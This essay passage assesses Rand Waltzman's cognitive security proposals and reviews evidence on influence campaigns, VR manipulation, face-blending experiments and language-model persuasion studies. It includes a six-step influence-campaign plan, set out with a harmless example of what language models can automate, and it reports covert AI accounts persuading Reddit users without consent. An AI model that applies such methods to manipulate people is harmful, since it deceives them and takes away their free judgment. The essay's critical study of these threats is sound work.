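Watts challenged Waltzman's approach most directly, though without naming him. "Cyber influence is a human challenge, not a technical one," he told the subcommittee. He called social media analysis packages "digital snake oil" and complained that they produced incomprehensible charts of dots and colored lines, a description that closely resembles an information map. He also thought plans involving the whole government left nobody in charge, and wanted a task force under a single agency.

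The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Waltzman's examples depend on an understanding of people, and he said that the Indian video required "no technical skill whatsoever". Watts wanted the government to start by mapping Russia's influence effort, and he favored software that analysts design for a threat they already understand. The winning team in DARPA's bot contest also relied on its analysts to find the first bots. Watts was right that understanding the threat should come before designing the software, and Waltzman's proposals would have been stronger with more detail about the analysts.

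### Do influence campaigns work?

A more basic objection, to the general idea rather than to Waltzman, is that influence campaigns may change very few minds. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans with the posts in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian troll accounts, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the trolls' posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

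The study covers only one platform and can't rule out small effects. It also leaves out the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats, and Watts considered stolen material the "nuclear fuel" of Russia's campaigns. Still, its findings seriously weaken the assumption that a large campaign must be effective.

Waltzman's own examples suggest a better reply. The Associated Press tweet gave traders a false report that called for immediate action, and they acted before they could check it. It didn't need to change anyone's politics. The Valhalla photographs likewise worked by forcing the Army to investigate. Defending against such attacks mostly means checking and answering quickly, and the evidence that they work is much stronger than the evidence that foreign posts can swing an election. Yet none of the twelve items on Waltzman's research agenda was a study of how much campaigns change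 what people believe or do.

### A term with many meanings

Researchers still don't agree on what cognitive security is. Linton (2016), in *Security and Risk in the Cognitive Era*, used the term at IBM for AI that helps protect computers, which is an unrelated meaning. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) lists several other definitions, including rational decision-making "under adversarial conditions" and a state of having "trusted boundaries" around cognitive assets. The review *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* criticizes the field for often lacking clear definitions and proposes its own.

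A vague term makes it hard to tell whether a program has succeeded. The best answer so far is to define cognitive security as something measurable. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people use accurate, constructive information to make "truth-aligned judgments and decisions". Researchers could, for example, show people true and false reports about a flood and count how many choose the safe evacuation route. But a low score might reflect poor education, so they would also have to test people without the false reports to measure the harm from the manipulation.

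In *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, Armstrong (2026) questions whether the related term "cognitive warfare" names anything new, arguing that the United States already knew this form of aggression at the start of the Cold War. Waltzman would agree in part, since he wrote that state propaganda is as old as states. He claimed only that it had become far cheaper, faster and easier to measure.

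### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

The objection with the greatest political effect is that a government that protects people's minds will end up policing their speech. *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground*, published by GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, warns that overly protective measures "can themselves become sources of insecurity". Automation increases the risk. Lahmann and colleagues describe projects that use AI to counter cognitive warfare, ranging from monitoring campaigns to automatically removing content.

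In Waltzman's defense, he did not ask for power to remove posts, and he wanted the center independent of the government. But he did not say who would decide what counts as manipulation. Cybenko and colleagues had already admitted that the line between advertising and cognitive hacking is hard to draw.

One way to limit the danger is to act against deceptive behavior instead of false claims. A platform can shut down a hijacked account or 25,000 fake ones without judging anybody's opinions, which would cover the Associated Press and Moscow cases. This approach would not cover the Indian video or the Valhalla photographs, because someone has to find out what happened before calling them false. In those cases, the safer response is to publish the evidence quickly and leave the posts up.

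### What became of the proposals

No one went on to create a national center on Waltzman's model. The military academy at West Point has a small Cognitive Security Research Lab. The Information Professionals Association's *The Case for a Cognitive Security Proving Ground* reports that in 2021 Brian Pierce, a researcher at the University of Maryland, called for a "proving ground" where government and industry could test defenses together. The Office of Net Assessment has not published the legal study, if it ever did one. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

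The government did set up several bodies to deal with foreign influence, but it has since closed or cut most of them.

| Body | Created | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | 2016 | Closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew it |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | 2017 | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| Disinformation Governance Board, Department of Homeland Security | April 2022 | Dissolved in August 2022 |
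| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 2022 | Marked for deep cuts in August 2025 |

The Global Engagement Center was weak from the start. Michael Lumpkin, its former head, told the 2017 hearing that it had less than $40 million that year and could only make suggestions to other agencies. Its critics, however, thought it had too much power. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had replaced it, accusing it of censoring Americans. Its defenders replied that it worked against foreign propaganda abroad.

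Official interest has since moved toward offense. The Information Professionals Association (2025) published a white paper on "maximizing" American cognitive warfare. In The Cipher Brief's *The Country's First Cognitive Advantage Chief*, an official named Chenoweth discusses how to give the president an "information option" besides military force and economic pressure. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had warned in *Building Resilience to Cognitive Warfare* (2024) that the word "warfare" could confine the subject to soldiers and spies.

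Neither group is well placed to help an ordinary American who sees a false report online. The cybersecurity expert Herb Lin made this point about the Pentagon to a House subcommittee, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021). At the time, the civilian bodies that might have provided that help still had staff and budgets.

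## Automated and personalized manipulation: his warnings, the evidence and his defenses

In his 2017 written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Waltzman also described six steps an attacker would take to plan an influence campaign. The steps are easiest to follow with a harmless example. Suppose a baker wants a town's summer fair to serve plum pie instead of the usual apple.

| Step | The baker's campaign | What language models can do now |
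|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the population into communities | Finds gardeners, football parents and a choir | Sort people by what they write about |
| 2. Find who is most susceptible to which message | Picks gardeners who complain about wasted plums | Guess interests and traits from posts, with uncertain accuracy |
| 3. Map how ideas flow in each community | Notices that the choir copies its conductor | Write and run the network analysis, if they have the data |
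| 4. Find the dominant narratives | "Apple pie is our tradition" | Read thousands of posts and summarize them |
| 5. Design and push a replacement | "The first fair served plum pie" | Write a version for each group and post it through automated accounts |
| 6. Monitor and adjust | Offers free slices when people ask for proof | Sort the replies and rewrite the message |

Whether this is disinformation depends on what the first fair served.

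Waltzman said in 2017 that technology could already carry out every step continuously and on a large scale, but could not fully automate the psychology. Researchers knew, for example, that overloaded people take shortcuts when they judge a message, and that familiar claims appeal to people even when they are false. Someone still had to turn such findings into messages by hand, and he called automating that work "the next stage in technology development". Language models can now do most of it. The baker can ask for ten versions of the plum story, each built on a different psychological finding, and get them in seconds.

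The third step has become harder for outsiders because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. The list also omits getting accounts and websites that people will trust, which a campaign needs if people are to see the posts a model writes. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers this under "infrastructure" in a similar list of stages.

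Waltzman has published little about generative AI. His May 2025 essay does not mention language models. The notes to The Cognitive Crucible's *#208 Rand Waltzman on Disinformation 101* (2024) list his posts on older subjects, such as cognitive denial of service. The 2025 notes from the MAD Warfare Podcast mention ChatGPT only in passing.

### Emotion, presence and the body

His later warnings are about virtual reality. In *Facebook misinformation is bad enough. The metaverse will be worse*, Waltzman (2022) asked Washington Post readers to imagine a candidate speaking to millions of people in the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Meta and other companies were building. In his scenario, each viewer sees the candidate's face subtly blended with their own and likes the candidate a little more without noticing the change.

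In his 2025 essay, Waltzman argued that emotion is the real target of such attacks, because people cannot make sensible decisions without it. He thought two features of virtual reality, presence and embodiment, would make emotional manipulation much stronger. Presence is the feeling of dealing with other people directly rather than through a computer. Embodiment is the feeling that the avatar representing a user in the virtual world is the user's actual body.

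Headsets and other wearable devices can also collect data about the real body. Skin sensors measure how intensely someone feels an emotion, and eye trackers show what caught their attention. Waltzman wrote that facial muscles reveal which emotion the person feels. Affective computing is technology that detects emotion and responds to it. A system can use these signals in a feedback loop, in which it shows a scene, measures the reaction, estimates the emotion and changes the scene. For example, a horror game might dim the lights whenever the player relaxes.

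In Waltzman's military example, an enemy hacks a virtual meeting place for soldiers and plants two fake soldiers whose conversation spreads panic. He expected virtual worlds to carry the full range of human communication, including gestures and facial expressions, within two to five years.

Therapists use virtual reality to trigger fear in patients with phobias. Waltzman wrote that the same technique could make people susceptible to false rumors, but he cited no experiment that tested this. The therapy shows that virtual reality can arouse emotion, but the patients have agreed to the treatment and already have the fear.

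The closest evidence comes from a Swiss experiment described in *Virtual Reality at the Ballot Box* (Tassinari, 2025), in which people voted on an imaginary plan for a Hyperloop, an ultra-fast train. Some then read arguments about it, while others took a virtual ride, and everyone voted again. The riders were more likely to switch to supporting the train, even if their ride included arguments against it, such as a broken ticket machine and a sick bag in the seatback. Many didn't notice these, and one said, "In VR, it just felt like I was on a fast train."

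This supports Waltzman's view that an experience can outweigh an argument. It also shows how hard it is to control an experience's effect, because the designers of the negative ride tried to put people off and failed. Most of the participants had never used virtual reality before, so some of the effect may wear off.

The evidence on body data is mixed. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues identified individual players among more than 55,000 users of a virtual reality game with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head and hand movements. Waltzman's warning that movement can identify someone like a fingerprint is sound. Reading emotions is much less reliable. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons. A feedback loop could still work without identifying the emotion,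 if the system repeated whatever kept a user's heart rate high.

The larger problem with the warning is that few people have moved into virtual worlds. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, while Facebook had nearly three billion. Meta has since shifted toward AI and smart glasses, and in January 2026 it cut about a tenth of the staff in its virtual reality division. Waltzman wrote in 2025 that social media would turn into virtual reality environments, but this has not happened so far.

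### The face-blending experiments

Waltzman's example of the candidate with a million faces rests on experiments at Stanford University. *Facial Identity Capture and Presidential Candidate Preference* (Bailenson, Iyengar and Yee, 2013), a repost of a 2005 conference paper, describes the best known of them. A week before the 2004 presidential election, the researchers showed a national sample of voters photos of George W. Bush and John Kerry side by side. One third of the voters saw Bush blended with their own face and Kerry with a stranger's. Another third saw the reverse, and nobody in either group noticed the blending. The rest saw the real photos.

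According to Stanford University's 2008 news report, there were 240 voters, and the blends were 40% voter and 60% candidate.

| Photos the voters saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Real photos | Bush ahead by 2 points |
| Bush blended with the voter | Bush ahead by 13 points |
| Kerry blended with the voter | Kerry ahead by 7 points |

Waltzman wrote in 2025 that one experiment found a "20% shift in voting" between a control group that saw no doctored images and a group that did. The figure is likely the gap between a 13-point lead for Bush in one group and a 7-point lead for Kerry in another, but both groups saw doctored photos. Compared with the results for the real photos, the lead moved 11 points toward Bush or 9 toward Kerry. Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so about one voter in twenty switching would be enough to produce either shift.

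Even the 20-point gap is uncertain. If the groups were of equal size, each had only 80 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The researchers had firmer evidence that the blend influenced independents and weak partisans but made little difference to committed Democrats and Republicans.

The effect was clearer with less familiar politicians. In a second experiment, the researchers used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, the 2006 candidates for Florida governor, whom most people in the national sample did not know. The blend moved preferences by about one point on a scale of roughly -4 to 4. The researchers called this shift extremely large, but the political scientist who reviewed the paper in Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* called it moderate. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for 2008, party and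 policy mattered more than faces. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they found no effect for well-known figures such as Bush, Kerry and Hillary Clinton.

Waltzman's 2022 article was more accurate than his 2025 essay, because it referred to "an unfamiliar political figure" and gave no number for votes. The scenario doesn't need a headset in either version. A campaign could put a blended photo in an online ad, and Jeremy Bailenson, who led the experiments, told PBS's *Seeing is believing* that this was technologically "trivial". He also said in 2008 that he knew of no campaign that had tried it and that people reacted badly when they found out. Good Authority's reviewer said that if both candidates did it, the effects would probably cancel out.

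### How much does tailoring add?

Waltzman told the Senate that "we have entered the age of mass customization of messaging, narrative, and persuasion". This combines the claim that machines can persuade large numbers of people with the claim that tailoring the message to each person makes it much more persuasive. Experiments with language models strongly support the first claim but provide much less support for the second.

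The largest test appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured their opinions before and after. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than one percentage point to the effect. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions added far more. The most effective instruction was to give lots of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values. But the models also made more false claims when the researchers pushed them to be more persuasive.

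These results also count against Waltzman's view that emotion is the real battlefield, at least in conversations about policy. They may not apply to a crowd that hears a rumor of a murder.

Smaller studies have mixed results. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those details, it was not reliably more persuasive than people. This is the best evidence that tailoring works, but the researchers split the 900 people among twelve conditions, so it carries less weight than a study of 77,000.

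In the most realistic and least ethical test, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users argue and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. Some accounts used a second model to guess each user's age, sex and politics from old posts. According to the researchers' draft, tailored comments changed minds 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. In April 2025, the team gave up plans to publish after the forum's moderators protested that nobody had consented. The forum attracts people who are open to persuasion, so the rates would be lower elsewhere, but tailoring added only one point, which fits the *Science* study.

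Chatbots can substantially shift voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade about 2,300 Americans to support one of the candidates. The bot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Forbidding the bot to use facts made it much less persuasive.

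All of these experiments used models that are now outdated, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models are more persuasive. Tailoring may also help in ways the experiments did not test, such as over months of conversation with a chatbot that someone trusts. But so far a manipulator gains more from a good argument, whether or not it is true, than from a psychological profile of the target.

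### Cheaper campaigns, unproven effects

Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but a real campaign has to get people's attention first. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) included the cost of doing so and estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is useful but not dramatic, and they judged that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale.

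AI saves propagandists the most money on text. In a study of more than 8,000 Americans, Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) compared real foreign propaganda with imitations written at almost no cost by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of people who read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

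The closest match to Waltzman's six steps is a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses internal company documents obtained by researchers at Vanderbilt University. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles, writes messages for particular people and adjusts them based on the response. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied running such operations.

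If the documents are accurate, a company has combined the steps Waltzman described eight years earlier into one automated product, which would be a success for his forecast. But companies tend to overstate their products in such documents, and the researchers have not shown that this one changed anyone's beliefs.

Investigators who have measured a campaign's audience have usually found it small. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, where 1 means a campaign stays within one community on one platform and 6 means it provokes a policy response or violence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it can count only the campaigns it catches.

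### A catalog and a canary

Waltzman's first technical proposal is a catalog of emotional manipulation techniques in virtual reality, which researchers would compile from the psychology and psychotherapy literature. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had compiled one, and in 2025 he was still proposing it as a first step. A catalog called DISARM exists for ordinary online campaigns, and the European Union's diplomatic service uses it to describe foreign operations in consistent terms. This makes the campaigns easier to compare, but there is little evidence that it makes the campaigns less effective.

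A catalog of manipulation techniques also helps people who want to use them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026) raised a related worry, that testing people for cognitive vulnerabilities "risks crossing into manipulation itself". The catalog's risk seems acceptable because the techniques would come from published research.

His other proposal is an "emotional canary in a coal mine", an artificial character that would wander through virtual worlds, sense attempts at emotional manipulation and send out a warning. He has not described a prototype.

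The canary would have trouble detecting the manipulation in Waltzman's main example. If each viewer sees the candidate's face blended with their own, the canary sees a blend with its own face, and nothing looks wrong. Catching this would take many canaries with different faces and a computer that compares what each one saw. Researchers already do something similar when they set up test accounts to find out how a platform treats different users.

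Even then, the canary would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary emotion. Films, sermons and charity appeals all try to make people feel something, so it could produce as many false alarms as the insider-threat detectors did. A character that listens to private conversations for signs of manipulation is also a form of surveillance. A simpler defense is to withhold the data. Apple's Vision Pro headset tracks users' eyes but does not share where they are looking with apps until they select something, which breaks part of the feedback loop without detecting manipulation.

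### Teaching people the tricks

Waltzman also wants to "inoculate" soldiers against cognitive attacks. In psychological inoculation, people see a weakened example of a manipulation technique, with an explanation, so that they recognize the real thing later. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In the laboratory, viewers became better at recognizing these techniques. When the team ran the videos as YouTube ads, viewers did about 5% better than a control group on a test question asked within a day.

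That gain is small, but an ad can deliver it cheaply to millions of people. Recognizing a trick in a quiz is also easier than resisting it in real life, and the Swiss train passengers show how easily people miss the persuasion around them.

Waltzman contributes to public education through "Disinformation 101", a series of LinkedIn posts. The titles are worded as if he were advising a manipulator, and include "Exploit the Need to Believe", "Sowing Seeds of Discord" and two numbered tips on cognitive denial of service. The podcast notes list the posts beside C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, a novel in which a senior devil teaches a junior one how to tempt people.

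Deepak adapted Waltzman's work in *Insider's Guide To Spreading Disinformation*, written for DemLabs, a group that builds technology for progressive campaigns. The guide reads like an advertisement ("Struggling to find new ways to mislead people?"). In it, Deepak offers help with lying, evading questions and intimidating journalists, then asks readers not to do any of it. The joke makes the lesson easy to remember. But the DemLabs site also ran headlines such as "Putin Republicans Block Aid For Ukraine", so many conservatives would probably dismiss the guide as partisan.

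There are no published tests of "Disinformation 101", but researchers have tested the same idea in games such as *Bad News*, in which players run a fake news site. Players afterwards rated false headlines as less reliable. But when Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed the data from five such studies in 2023, they found that players had mostly become more suspicious of everything, including true headlines. This is a serious problem for any course in manipulation, because propagandists also benefit when the public believes nothing. Lessons should therefore include true examples, and tests should check whether people still believe them.

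### Competing stories

In the 2025 podcast, Waltzman argued that censorship fails but "displacement storytelling" might work. This means offering people a better story rather than deleting the bad one. It is the fifth step of his influence campaign, used in defense.

Good evidence supports displacement. People find it hard to give up an explanation until they have a new one. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire that seemed to have started in a closet full of paint and gas cylinders. When the readers later learned that the closet had been empty, many went on blaming the paint. They blamed it much less if they were also given another cause, such as arson.

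The claim that censorship fails is too sweeping. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation on the platform then fell, including among people who had followed the banned accounts. They could not fully separate the effect of the ban from the end of the election dispute, and some of the users moved to other sites. Removal may still be the wrong policy for a free society, even if it works.

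Language models can also help with the competing stories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model answered each person's own reasons with specific evidence, which a general leaflet cannot do. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Rand describes this research in Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*.

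*The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship*, an opinion article on the homeland security site HSToday, argues that such replies fail when the false belief came from a chatbot. Someone who reaches a conclusion over weeks of friendly conversation with an AI feels that the reasoning was their own, so there is "no external narrative to counter". The Costello experiment weakens this argument, since conspiracy believers also tend to think they reached their views on their own. But the experiment did not include people who got their beliefs from an AI companion they trusted, and such people might be much harder to persuade.
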